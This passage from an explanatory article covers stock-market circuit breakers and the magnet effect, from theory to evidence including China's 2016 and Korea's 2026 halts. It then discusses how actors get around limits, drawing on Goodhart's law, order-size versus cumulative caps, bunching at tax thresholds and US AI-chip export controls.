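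The 6% figure also depends on the assumption that investors could lose almost everything during the closure, which they guard against in advance. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption in 2017 with a version in which the dividend moves in 500 small steps and cannot lose more than about half its value by the end of the day. Optimists can then keep some of their borrowed positions through a halt. The results are much the same as before when optimists start with 30% or 60% of the wealth. When they start with 90%, as in the main example, the results reverse, and the circuit breaker raises prices and lowers volatility.

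### Large traders who hold back

Small investors can do little about whether a halt happens, so their best response is to leave the market before it does. A trader big enough to trigger the halt may instead trade less as the limit approaches. Subrahmanyam (1995) studied such traders in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade*. According to Sifat, Mohamad and Hamid (2018) in *An investigation of magnet effect via overnight returns*, the argument is that informed traders, who know something about a share's value that its price doesn't yet reflect, scale back their trading near a limit to avoid triggering it.

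Suppose a fund knows that a share trading at $100 is worth only $90, and that trading stops if the price falls to $95. If the fund sells quickly, it will trigger the halt with much of its holding unsold. It does better to sell slowly and keep the price around $97 for as long as it can. In the random-walk example, if this restraint lowers *s* from 1% to 0.75%, the chance of reaching a limit 1% away falls from 32% to 18%.

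In this case the share stays overpriced for longer, and anyone who buys it at $97 overpays by $7, so fewer halts are not necessarily an improvement. Other traders may also pay more to trade. In *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, Subrahmanyam (1997) analysed a market in which informed traders move first and dealers then set prices in response. When the informed traders held back, trading costs rose for small investors, even though rules of this kind can be designed to reduce those costs.

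The 1995 paper suggested making halts partly random. According to Sifat and colleagues, this would give informed traders less reason to withdraw at a particular price. *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012) describes the same idea as a way to discourage people from rushing to trade early. In both cases, randomness would help because traders would know less about where the limit is.

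### How a halt can stop a run

The case for circuit breakers starts from a similar fear that arises without a halt. People may sell early because they expect to need cash later, when everyone else will be selling too. This resembles a bank run, in which depositors withdraw money they don't need because they fear others will get there first.

Suppose 100 investors each own one share, worth $10 to anyone who can keep it. Each sale lowers the price by 2 cents, because the dealer who buys the shares wants compensation for holding more of them. There is a 20% chance that all 100 investors will need cash tomorrow. If they all wait and then need cash, their sales push the price from $10 to $8, and they receive an average of about $9 each. Waiting is therefore worth $9.80 on average. But an investor who sells today while the others wait gets almost $10.

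The others can work this out too, so more of them sell. Once about 25 people sell today, selling is no longer the better choice. The sellers then get about $9.75 on average, and those who wait can expect the same. Everyone is 5 cents worse off than if they had all waited, and four times in five nobody turns out to need the cash.

Halting today's selling would solve the problem, because investors would have to wait until they knew whether they needed to sell. But a fixed limit may also stop them from selling tomorrow. In this example, any limit tight enough to block 25 unnecessary sales today would also block most of the 100 necessary ones tomorrow.

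Draus and Van Achter analysed when a limit can stop the unnecessary sales without blocking the necessary ones. Their model has two rounds of trading, and investors learn only in the second whether they must sell. The outcome depends on how tight the limit is, compared with how far selling moves the price, and on how much investors expect to lose if they have to sell late:

| Limit | Expected loss from selling late | What happens |
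|---|---|---|
| Very loose | Any | The limit never acts, so it cannot prevent a run |
| Tight | Small | Early selling is too light to cause a halt, but selling in the second round would cause one, so more people may sell early |
| Intermediate | Large | Trading halts in the first round, and in the second only people who need cash sell |
| Very tight | Large | Trading halts in both rounds, and people who need cash cannot get it |

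The intermediate limit gives the best possible result, because it stops the run without blocking anyone who needs to sell. But the tight limit can produce a magnet effect, even though the model was meant to show how halts help. Investors expect the market to be shut when they need it, so they sell beforehand, much as Subrahmanyam's traders do.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) extends the argument by letting the shock that makes everybody need cash arrive in either period. If it arrives in the first, people are right to sell then and a halt hurts them. If it hasn't arrived, early selling is at best harmless and at worst wasteful. A regulator who sees heavy selling may not be able to tell which is happening, so the best threshold depends on how likely each case is. The limit should be loose when a shock has probably arrived already, and tight when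 there is a moderately high chance of one later, because much of the early selling is then unnecessary.

A tight limit can backfire when a later shock is possible but unlikely. Without one, most investors would decide that selling early wasn't worth the poor price. A tight limit stops the price from falling far, which caps what they can lose by selling early, so more of them sell. Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits the failure of China's circuit breaker, which regulators suspended in its first week in January 2016.

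A pause may have other benefits that these models leave out. According to an assessment published by the UK Government, orders can build up during a halt and then trade together when the market reopens, which may give better prices than filling them one by one in a panic. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) argued that well-designed halts may reduce the shortage of information that makes it hard for markets to absorb very heavy trading.

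### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes is wrong with the market before a halt is added. Chen and colleagues deliberately started from a market that works well, so a halt had little to fix except some investors' mistaken bets. Draus and Van Achter started from a market prone to runs. According to an overview by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, most theoretical results favour free trading over halts, because a halt stops prices from reflecting all available information. Those results are weaker evidence against halts if the free market in the models has no panics.

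The models also differ in whether anyone can sell before the limit is reached. In the run models, a halt can stop most of an early rush because all the early orders arrive in the same round. In the model of Chen and colleagues, trading is continuous, so traders always have some room to sell before the price reaches the threshold. Real markets are closer to continuous, which favours the magnet effect. But in a crash, the price can reach the threshold so quickly that few people have time to react to the limit, as probably happened in the E-mini market on 6 May 2010. Anticipation should therefore matter more in a decline that lasts for hours.

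The size of the traders and the length of the halt also matter. When prices near a limit that would close the market for the day, many small investors have good reason to rush to trade, but a single large fund has good reason to slow down. Neither has much reason to change its plans for a five-second pause, unless it trades on a timescale of seconds.

These conditions can change from day to day while the threshold stays fixed. A 7% fall might come from investors who need cash, a run, or bad news that justifies the lower price, and a rule that measures only price responds the same way to all three. In Vereckey's article, Chen calls a circuit breaker based on price alone "probably not a great idea" and wants regulators to look for more direct evidence that trading has become disorderly.

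## Do traders crowd towards price limits in practice?

Testing for a magnet effect is difficult because a price gets near its limit only after a large move. Whatever caused that move may also push the price to the limit, so a share that moves quickly through the last 1% might have done the same without a limit.

The way researchers choose their cases can also create the appearance of a magnet effect. Suppose a share's price follows a random walk, and a researcher studies only the days when it hits its limit, leaving out those when it came close and turned back. On the days studied, the average distance from the limit grows roughly with the square root of the time before the hit, so the price is about 3.2 times as far away thirty minutes before the hit as it is three minutes before. Nearly a third of the half-hour's movement therefore falls in the last three minutes, and the price seems to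 accelerate towards the limit even though no trader has reacted to it.

A study therefore needs a comparison case that shows roughly what would have happened without the limit. Researchers have found several:

- They include approaches that turned back, and ask whether the next price move depends on the distance to the limit after allowing for recent moves.
- They draw an imaginary limit at a price where no rule applies, and check whether prices accelerate towards that as well.
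- They follow the same shares before and after an exchange changes the limit.
- They use account records to see who traded near the limit and what those people did next.

### Daily price limits on single shares

Most tests use daily price limits, which block trades in a share at prices more than a set percentage away from the previous day's close. Trading can continue at the limit price, but it usually stops or nearly stops.

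Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied Taiwan's exchange when it had a 7% price limit. They found that prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit and weakly towards the lower one. The result held after they controlled for momentum, the tendency of a moving price to keep moving, and in data from another period. Hsieh, Kim and Yang (2009), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, used a different method on the same exchange, estimating the probability that the next price change would be a rise or a fall. They found that a move towards the limit became more likely as the price approached it.

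*An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* (Du, Liu and Rhee, 2005) examines the half-hour before each of 3,460 limit hits in 385 South Korean shares between September 1998 and March 1999. Prices, trading volume and volatility accelerated, typically from about 20 minutes before the hit. Traders also switched to market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available. Before hits on the 12% upper limit then in force, market orders to buy rose from 0.4 to 3.3 standard deviations above their normal level. This switch is the most direct sign of hurry in any of these studies, because a trader who uses a market order gives up control of the price to be sure of trading.

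Some of the price acceleration must come from choosing days when prices hit the limit and then looking backwards, and comparing those days with ordinary ones does not remove it. Du and colleagues made a better comparison by using an imaginary limit. After the real limit had risen to 15%, they looked at shares crossing 12% on their way up to it. In their regression, prices accelerated at a rate of 0.021 before these crossings and 0.038 before hits on the real limit. More than half of the acceleration therefore appeared at a price where no rule applied, and the ratio was similar for trading volume. The rest is evidence of a magnet effect, and the true effect is larger if traders passing 12% were already reacting to the limit at 15%. Du and colleagues found no magnet effect on Nasdaq, a US market that had no daily limits.

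They also found less acceleration under the 15% limit than under the 12% one (0.038 compared with 0.062 for upper-limit hits), which suggests that narrower limits attract prices more strongly. But the two periods also differed in other ways. The exchange changed its trading hours on the same day as the limit, and the market rose 66% in the months before the change, compared with 20% in the months after.

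In Shanghai, *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* reports that prices moved faster and trading became more intense when prices were about to hit a limit. Near the lower limit, however, trading volume was below normal, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices was unusually wide. A rush of sellers should raise volume if there are buyers to meet it, so prices there may have dropped quickly mainly because buyers had withdrawn. The study itself suggests that individual investors panicked because they feared being unable to sell, and that traders who could choose when to trade acted strategically.

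Malaysia's exchange has a much wider limit of 30%. *Trading aggression when price limit hits are imminent* (Mohamad and Sifat, 2018) used trading records from 2015 to 2017, timed to the millisecond. It found a moderate magnet effect for most shares, and a stronger one near lower limits. Near some upper limits, investors instead held back from trading, which the paper calls a "repellent effect". The large informed traders in Subrahmanyam's model also hold back, though the pattern alone does not show that such traders were responsible.

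In Taiwan, traders crowded towards the upper limit more strongly than the lower one. Boonyasitphawee (2020), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found the same in Thailand, with only inconsistent effects at the lower limit. Fear of being unable to sell cannot explain a stronger effect when prices are rising. Buyers may fear being unable to buy, but they may also have noticed that a share that closes at its upper limit is easy to sell at a profit the next morning.

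### Buying up to the limit in Shenzhen

The best evidence on this second motive comes from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) uses the exchange's account records for 2012 to 2015. Ordinary shares there could rise or fall by up to 10% a day, and they closed at the upper limit 21,005 times in those four years.

Suppose a share closed yesterday at 100 yuan, and today's good news justifies a rise of 8%. Most investors don't know exactly what the news is worth. If speculators buy enough to push the closing price to the limit of 110 yuan, other investors can't tell whether 110 was the right price or whether the limit cut the rise short. Many will assume the price had further to go and will pay the speculators more than 110 yuan for their shares the next morning. The speculators can do this without conspiring, because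 they can all see which shares are rising fast and join in.

Prices behaved as this account predicts. A share that closed at its upper limit opened 2.44% higher the next day, relative to similar shares. Shares that rose by 9% to 10% without reaching the limit opened 0.51% lower. After 120 trading days, or about six months, the average share that had hit its limit was 1.21% below its closing price on the day it did so, again relative to similar shares. Somebody who bought at the opening price the morning after that day had lost about 3.6%.

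Account records show that individuals with more than 10 million yuan in shares (about $1.6 million at the time) together bought 0.69% of a company's tradable shares on the day its price hit the limit and sold 0.51% the next day. Their trading on an average day was only 0.44%. Smaller investors sold on the day of the hit and bought the next day. The more the large investors bought, the further the price later fell, and their average purchase was associated with an extra fall of 2.27% over 120 days. On ordinary days their purchases were followed by further rises, so poor choice of shares alone does not explain the falls.

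The traders might still have bought anything that rose quickly and sold it to latecomers, even without a limit. To separate the two explanations, Chen, Gao and colleagues studied 119 companies whose limit narrowed from 10% to 5%. The limit narrows when the exchange gives a company "special treatment" status, usually after two years of losses. Investors can generally tell by the end of January which companies will receive this status, but the narrower limit starts only in March or April.

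Before the change, large investors bought 0.11% of the tradable shares on days when the price rose by more than 5%, and bought slightly more the next day. Afterwards, they bought 0.15% on days when the price hit the 5% limit and sold 0.05% the next day. The companies were the same and their losses were already public, so the switch from buying to selling on the second day is good evidence that the limit itself changed behaviour. Prices also fell back about 17 percentage points further between the 11th day and the 120th than they had before the change.

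Other results from this test are weaker than they look. Prices rose more on the morning after a hit than they had after similar rises before the change. But a 5% limit also interrupts rises that the news fully justifies, and delays the rest of the rise until the next day. Days with gains of more than 4% also became more common, which Chen, Gao and colleagues take as a sign that tighter limits amplify price swings. But a 10% rise that once took one day now takes two days of about 5%, so large daily gains would become somewhat more common even if nobody traded differently.

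Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that this buying explains the magnet effect at upper limits. Daily totals cannot confirm that, because they don't show whether large investors' orders made the price rise faster in the last minutes before it hit the limit. But the argument fits with the findings of Darby, Zhang and Zhang, who studied Chinese shares between 2010 and 2017 and concluded that price limits worsened the destabilising effect of very large trades.

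Deliberate exploitation like this differs from the hurried trading in the theoretical models. A hurried seller wants to get out before the limit takes effect and would be happier without it, whereas a speculator in Shenzhen needs the limit, because the profit comes from other people's uncertainty about where the price would have gone. Researchers can tell these motives apart in the trading records, because speculators have to reverse their trades the next day and hurried traders have no particular reason to. Hurried trading can also occur at either limit, but to profit at the lower limit speculators would have had to sell short, which was difficult and costly in Shenzhen. Large investors did not try it, and sold both on the day the price hit the lower limit and on the next day.

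An auction soon after the price hits its limit, like the one in the US Limit Up-Limit Down system, should reduce both problems. Hurried traders would know that they could trade again within minutes, and everybody would find out how far the price would have gone. Faster enforcement would not affect the Shenzhen strategy, which takes a night to pay off and requires no fast trading.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

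China's market-wide circuit breaker of January 2016 is the most famous case of a suspected magnet effect. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, had lost 45% in three months the previous summer. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that regulators consulted the public in September 2015, announced the rule on 4 December and put it into effect on 1 January. All trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% up or down from the previous close, and the market closed for the day if it moved 7%.

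On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., and trading stopped for 15 minutes. It ended for the day at 1:33, when the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit the 5% threshold at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the 7% threshold at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Excluding the halt, the market had been open for less than 15 minutes. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker from the next day.

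A 15-minute pause does little harm to most investors, but the second threshold was only 2 percentage points below the first, and anybody who still held shares when the index reached it could not sell until the next day. People who wanted to sell therefore had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed. The speed of the last falls fits this explanation, but it would also fit a market that had not finished reacting to bad news when the first halt interrupted it.

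Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect using minute-by-minute prices of futures on the index. As the index approached the 5% threshold, price jumps, meaning moves too large and sudden for recent volatility to explain, became more likely. Neither the probability of a further fall nor ordinary volatility increased. They counted 10 jumps in 624 minutes under the circuit breaker, compared with 13 in 2,700 minutes just before its introduction, and the average jump was more than twice as large. In a period without the circuit breaker when the index moved far enough to have triggered one, the distance to the threshold had no significant effect on the chance of a jump.

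Demand for immediate trading also increased near the threshold, while the supply of standing orders hardly changed, which suggests that traders were rushing to trade. In contrast, trading volume fell near Shanghai's lower limits for single shares.

These results come from four trading days with two large falls. Jian and colleagues excluded everything after the first halt on each day because the halt could distort the figures, so their tests do not cover the final drops from 5% to 7%. They also take the view that no major economic news arrived during those days, but if traders had other reasons to sell, those reasons could explain the jumps. The pattern only partly matches the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, because under that model volatility itself should have risen near the threshold. Chen and colleagues, who built that model, report that their own empirical analysis supports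 its predictions.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, compared Chinese A shares, which are mainly for domestic investors, with B shares, which trade in foreign currency, on the same two days. The effects of the halts spilled over between the two markets. They concluded that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed their adjustment to information, and added to volatility and speculation. They also found that unequal information and shortages of liquidity influenced the magnet effect near the thresholds.

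The case for a magnet effect is harder to judge if prices were still adjusting downwards when the first halt began, because the index might have reached 7% anyway. The rule clearly failed to calm the market, but it is harder to show that it caused the falls.

### European interruptions that slowed trading

*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) provides the strongest evidence against a general magnet effect. It examines 3,271 volatility interruptions on two major European trading venues. A volatility interruption replaces continuous trading with a short auction once the price leaves a permitted range. As the price approached the threshold, trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility all gradually declined, and falling prices even began to reverse. If traders had been crowding towards the threshold, trading should have become heavier and more aggressive.

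The sample includes only cases in which the price reached the threshold. This selection tends to exaggerate acceleration, which makes finding a slowdown more striking.

The pattern was the same whether high-frequency traders were more or less active. Clapham found no sign that fast traders fled first, although this might have been expected, since even a short auction is a long time for a program that trades in milliseconds.

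Whether the venue disclosed its price limits also made no difference. Undisclosed limits, which some venues use to discourage strategic trading, offer an unusually good comparison because traders can't deliberately run from, or push towards, a price they don't know. Traders may be able to guess a hidden limit from earlier interruptions, which would weaken the comparison, but that would not explain why trading also slowed at known limits.

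Several studies of futures on government bonds, farm products and share indices also found no magnet effect, according to the review by Du and colleagues. In one of these studies, Berkman and Steenbeek examined Japan's Nikkei 225 index futures, which traded in both Osaka and Singapore. They attributed the lack of a magnet effect to the close links between the two markets. A trader who expected to be unable to sell in Osaka could sell in Singapore, and so had less reason to rush.

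### The halts of 2020 and 2026

Before 2020, US circuit breakers had halted the whole market on only one day, in October 1997. According to Du and colleagues, Goldstein and Kavajecz found that sellers on the New York Stock Exchange switched to market orders in the nine minutes before that halt. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the circuit breakers halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time after a 7% fall. Three of these halts came within minutes of the opening, after prices had fallen overnight, so traders had little time to crowd towards the threshold during the session. The market did not reach the next threshold on any of those days. That threshold was 6 percentage points below the first, compared with 2 in China.

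*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined nine market-wide halts in six countries that month. Returns accelerated substantially before the halts and traders' behaviour became more alike, which the paper treats as a magnet effect. But before most of the halts, trading volume fell and the market became more stable, which does not fit a rush to sell. A random walk also tends to show this kind of acceleration when it is traced backwards from the point where it hit a limit. Dong and colleagues reproduced the main patterns in a simulated market with price limits, which shows that a magnet effect could produce them but not that it did.

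South Korea has since halted trading unusually often. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the Kospi, the main share index, falls 8% from the previous close. On 6 November 2026, the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to the Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Two of the halts came on consecutive days, 28 and 29 July.

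A count of halts alone cannot show a magnet effect, because small changes in volatility greatly change how often a price reaches a distant threshold. Under the random-walk formula from the previous section, a market with a daily standard deviation of 2% touches a limit 8% below its previous close about once in 16,000 trading days. With a standard deviation of 3%, it touches the limit about once in 130 days, and with 4%, about once in 22. Real markets have more extreme days than a random walk, but a run of halts could still come from high volatility alone.

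Prokerala's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports an average gap of 3.3% between the Korean index's daily high and low, the second-largest for any first half on record. The exchange interrupted trading in single shares 29,357 times in those six months, up from the previous record of 24,401 in the first half of 2020. Again, this count does not show whether the thresholds attracted any of the price moves.

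Traders had plenty of other reasons to sell. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) linked the halt of 13 July to strikes between the United States and Iran. The Korea Times also reported that the halt of 28 July came after investors who doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off sold chip makers' shares. The halt of 6 November came three minutes after the market opened, following an overnight fall in US technology shares. Like most of the US halts of 2020, it left hardly any time for crowding.

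South Korea also has a "sidecar", which suspends program trading for five minutes after a sharp move in share-index futures. According to Im's *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (2026), the Kospi market had 49 sidecars by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008. Im points out that the trigger makes it hard to tell a real threat to the market from a brief mismatch between futures and shares or a single large program trade.

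The secondary market, Kosdaq, gives a slightly better hint of overshooting. On 15 October it triggered a sidecar and then a circuit breaker, and closed more than 7% down. By the following afternoon it had regained 5.27%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). Prices should rebound if people sold only because they feared a halt, but volatile markets often rebound for other reasons.

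There seems to be no published test of the 2026 halts yet. A useful test would leave out the halts just after the opening and compare how the index moved between falls of 6% and 8% with how it moved across an equally wide range further from the threshold, on equally turbulent days.

### What might reconcile the findings

The evidence best fits the idea that crowding depends on how long a limit can shut traders out. The clearest evidence of crowding comes from daily limits, which can keep people from trading until the next day, and China's circuit breaker could do the same at its 7% threshold. Europe's interruptions end quickly, and the models predict little crowding before short halts.

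Width probably matters as well, but the evidence is less consistent. The Korean results and those for Shenzhen's special-treatment companies suggest that narrower limits cause more trouble. Yet even Malaysia's 30% limit had a moderate magnet effect. Width may mainly affect how often a price gets near the limit, and have less influence on what traders do once it is there.

Investors also differ in how they react to price limits. Tu, Chang and Wong (2009), in *Are magnet effects caused by uninformed traders?*, found strong evidence that uninformed individuals caused the magnet effect in Taiwan, and no significant effect where institutions did most of the trading. In Shenzhen, the investors who drove prices up to the limit were wealthy and apparently well informed, but their strategy depended on less experienced investors who would buy from them the next morning. Both findings suggest that crowding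 is more likely in a market with many inexperienced investors.

These investors also make the magnet effect harder to measure. Gao, Jiang and colleagues found that new investors produce daily price momentum in several emerging markets, but that there is little of it in developed ones. Prices therefore tend to keep moving in the same direction in the sorts of market where researchers most often report magnet effects. Researchers who don't allow for momentum could mistake it for the pull of a limit.

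The option to trade elsewhere could explain the results for Nikkei futures, and perhaps some of those for Europe, where many shares trade on several venues. Traders do not have this option when a halt covers the whole market, as in China.

These conditions tend to occur together. The Asian markets with the clearest effects had day-long limits, many individual investors and few other places to trade, while the European venues differed in most of these respects. Comparing the two regions therefore cannot show which condition matters most. Changes within a single market are more informative, but the best examples so far, in South Korea and Shenzhen, were changes in the width of the limit. To find out whether the length of a halt matters more, researchers would need an exchange that changed only the length of its halts and kept its thresholds the same.

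## What happens when a limit measures only part of the danger?

Traders who crowd towards a price limit make the price reach it sooner. Actors can also deliberately stay within a limit and do the same harm through another quantity, market or product that the limit does not measure. This displacement can be hard to notice because the measured quantity stays within bounds and the limit appears to be working.

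Suppose a regulator worries about how much funds bet on the price of oil. Funds bet partly with futures, which the regulator can see, and partly with private contracts called swaps, which it can't. In past records, futures made up about half of each fund's bet. A $100 million cap on futures would therefore keep each fund's total to about $200 million if funds kept the same mix, but the cap gives them a reason to shift toward swaps. A fund that wants to bet $500 million can hold $100 million in futures and $400 million in swaps.

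The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975. Goodhart's law, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In this example, the pattern is that futures make up half of the total. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites formal results in which the law holds or fails depending partly on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal.

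*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law, which it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant:

- **Regressional:** the measure is only loosely related to the goal. Some funds always held more swaps than average, so the cap would miss part of their bets even if nobody reacted to it.
- **Extremal:** the relationship changes at values far outside past experience.
- **Causal:** changing the measure need not change the goal. Cutting a fund's futures does not by itself cut its total bet.
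- **Adversarial:** somebody games the measure deliberately.

Displacement is mainly adversarial, but it works because of the causal weakness. Better statistics help with the regressional problem, since the regulator can estimate how many swaps funds usually hold and lower the cap to allow for them. Statistics help much less with displacement, because funds can change their proportion of swaps again. To deal with displacement, the regulator has to measure the total or make swaps expensive enough that funds don't want to switch to them.

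### Limits on single actions and limits on their total

Often the limit doesn't measure the number of actions. Suppose a broker's computer blocks any order above $1 million, and a faulty program sends 100 orders a second, each for exactly $1 million. Every order passes, and if nobody notices for a minute, the program sends 6,000 orders worth $6 billion in total.

The total value of the orders is the size of each order multiplied by the number of orders per second and the number of seconds, and a cap on order size controls only the first of these. Cutting the cap to $100,000 reduces the total to $600 million, but a program that adapts can make up the difference by sending ten times as many orders. A cumulative limit adds up the value of the orders and blocks any that would push the total over the limit. If the broker sets it at $50 million, the faulty program can send only 50 of its $1 million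 orders, which takes half a second. A program that switches to smaller orders can send more of them, but the total still cannot pass $50 million. Knight Capital needed a cumulative limit on its router.

The US market access rule, under which the SEC fined Knight, requires checks on single orders as well as credit and capital thresholds applied "in the aggregate" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, applies the same idea to prices. A firm that splits up a large order can compare each slice with the market price when the first slice went out. Suppose that price was $100 and each slice trades 1% below the one before. After ten slices the price is down to about $90.40, but a check against the latest price would register only 1% moves. A 5% limit measured from the original $100 would stop the sixth slice.

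Cumulative limits also have gaps. If the $50 million total resets at the start of each minute, a program can send $50 million in the last second of one minute and another $50 million in the first second of the next. A rolling one-minute total prevents this but still allows $3 billion in an hour, so the broker also needs a limit over a longer period. A customer with accounts at ten brokers could send $50 million through each. Only someone who can see all ten accounts, usually an exchange or a regulator, can limit the total.

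### How economists measure bunching

When actors stay just inside a threshold, cases cluster there, a pattern economists call bunching. To measure it, they count cases in narrow ranges on both sides of the threshold. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts further away, where the threshold should have little influence, and use the curve to predict how many cases there would have been nearby without the threshold.

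Suppose people who earn more than $100,000 must pay an extra $1,500 in tax:

| Income | People predicted by the curve | People counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98,000–$99,000 | 510 | 510 | 0 |
| $99,000–$100,000 | 500 | 740 | +240 |
| $100,000–$101,000 | 490 | 350 | −140 |
| $101,000–$102,000 | 480 | 410 | −70 |
| $102,000–$103,000 | 470 | 440 | −30 |
| $103,000–$104,000 | 460 | 460 | 0 |

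There are 240 more people below the threshold than the predicted 500, an excess of 48%. The range above it is 240 people short, which suggests that the extra people came from there. The method depends on the curve, because a natural peak in incomes near $100,000 would also look like bunching.

The 350 people who still earn between $100,000 and $101,000 take home less after the extra tax than somebody who earns exactly $100,000, so presumably they don't know about the threshold or can't easily change their income. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) used cases like these in Pakistani tax data to estimate how much such obstacles limit people's responses. It found too many taxpayers on the low-tax side of the cutoffs and too few on the other. An early version of the study, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, reports that the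 obstacles greatly weakened the bunching. A trading program that can resize its orders instantly faces fewer such obstacles, so its orders should bunch more sharply.

*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) examined US incomes at which the tax rate changes. One was the income at which the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners, stops growing with earnings. The self-employed clearly bunched at that income, but other taxpayers did not. Employers report their workers' wages to the tax office, whereas the self-employed largely report their own earnings. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the results.

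Bunching therefore shows that people responded to a threshold, but not whether the harm fell. It can even be a sign of a well-set cap. A plumber who turns down work to stay below a threshold looks the same in the tax data as one who hides cash income. Likewise, a regulator who sees orders bunched just under $1 million needs to know whether traders are trading less or splitting their orders.

### Export controls on AI chips

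Counting cases is less useful when only a few products lie near the threshold, but it may then be possible to follow how each one was designed. US export controls on AI chips provide a record, with dates, of such a contest between regulators and designers. People enforce these rules and decide on licences, so the controls are not automatic safeguards, but their thresholds are fixed, public numbers.

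On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) to keep China from obtaining chips for training advanced AI models. The rule controlled only chips that reached two thresholds, one for processing power and one for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The second matters because large models train on many chips at once. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it was set at 600 gigabytes per second, and the control took effect on 21 October.

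The A100, a chip from the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, transferred data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By 8 November, 32 days after the rule came out, Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* (2022) was reporting on the A800, a replacement for Chinese customers. The A800 transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to The Express Tribune, and Nvidia's spokesperson said it met the government's "clear test". The redesign took longer than 32 days. Nvidia said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, and it had already warned in August that restrictions threatened about $400 million of quarterly sales, according to Fortune (2023).

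The A800's slower connections made it somewhat worse for training large models, so the threshold had some effect. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) concluded that the threshold had missed chips with "nearly comparable" training ability. This revision appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023, 50 weeks after the reports of the A800, and took effect on 17 November.

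The revision dropped the transfer-rate test and relied on total processing performance, a score for processing power. The strictest controls applied to data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones, the revision also measured performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scored 1,600 or more fell under the same controls if its density was at least 5.92.

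Suppose a designer splits a chip that scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres into three equal parts. Each part scores 1,600, but its density is still 6 per square millimetre, so the control still applies. If the designer splits the chip into four, each part scores 1,200, too low for the control's 1,600 minimum. A density limit works better than a limit on each chip's power because splitting a chip doesn't change its density, but the minimum leaves a gap for buyers willing to connect many weak chips.

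Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It scored just under 2,400, the threshold at which a lower tier of controls began for less dense chips. The H20 had much less processing power than Nvidia's best chips but very fast memory, which helps with running trained models. The new thresholds did not measure memory speed. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and said that summer that it would grant them.

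Later changes did not always tighten the rules. Until January 2026, the government normally refused licences to export advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This covers Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the A800. The change was meant to allow more exports, but it also filled two gaps in measurement by adding memory bandwidth and by capping total shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the number sold for use in the United States. Because the cap applies to each product separately and rises with US sales, it still sets no fixed limit on the total computing power that China can buy.

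Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could also rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. A rule about where chips go does not measure who uses them. The government knew about this as early as October 2023, when its revision cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres outside China and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules.

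A rule on remote access took effect just over three years later, on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (equal to 2,500 chips that score 4,800 each) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up in China, though it exempts some US companies there.

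The 12 million limit is cumulative and counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Several unconnected data centres could each provide slightly less than 12 million without reaching the limit. Unconnected sites are poorly suited to training one large model, but they could run many copies of a finished one. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster was advising operators to check whether it would treat their sites as linked, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers.

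Nvidia's redesigned chip, the A800, reached the market about a month after the first rule. The government took about a year to respond to it and three years to control remote access. Earlier detection would have shortened the A800 delay at most, because the government had already identified remote access in 2023. It then changed its mind about the wider policy. It issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025 but did not enforce it from that May, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

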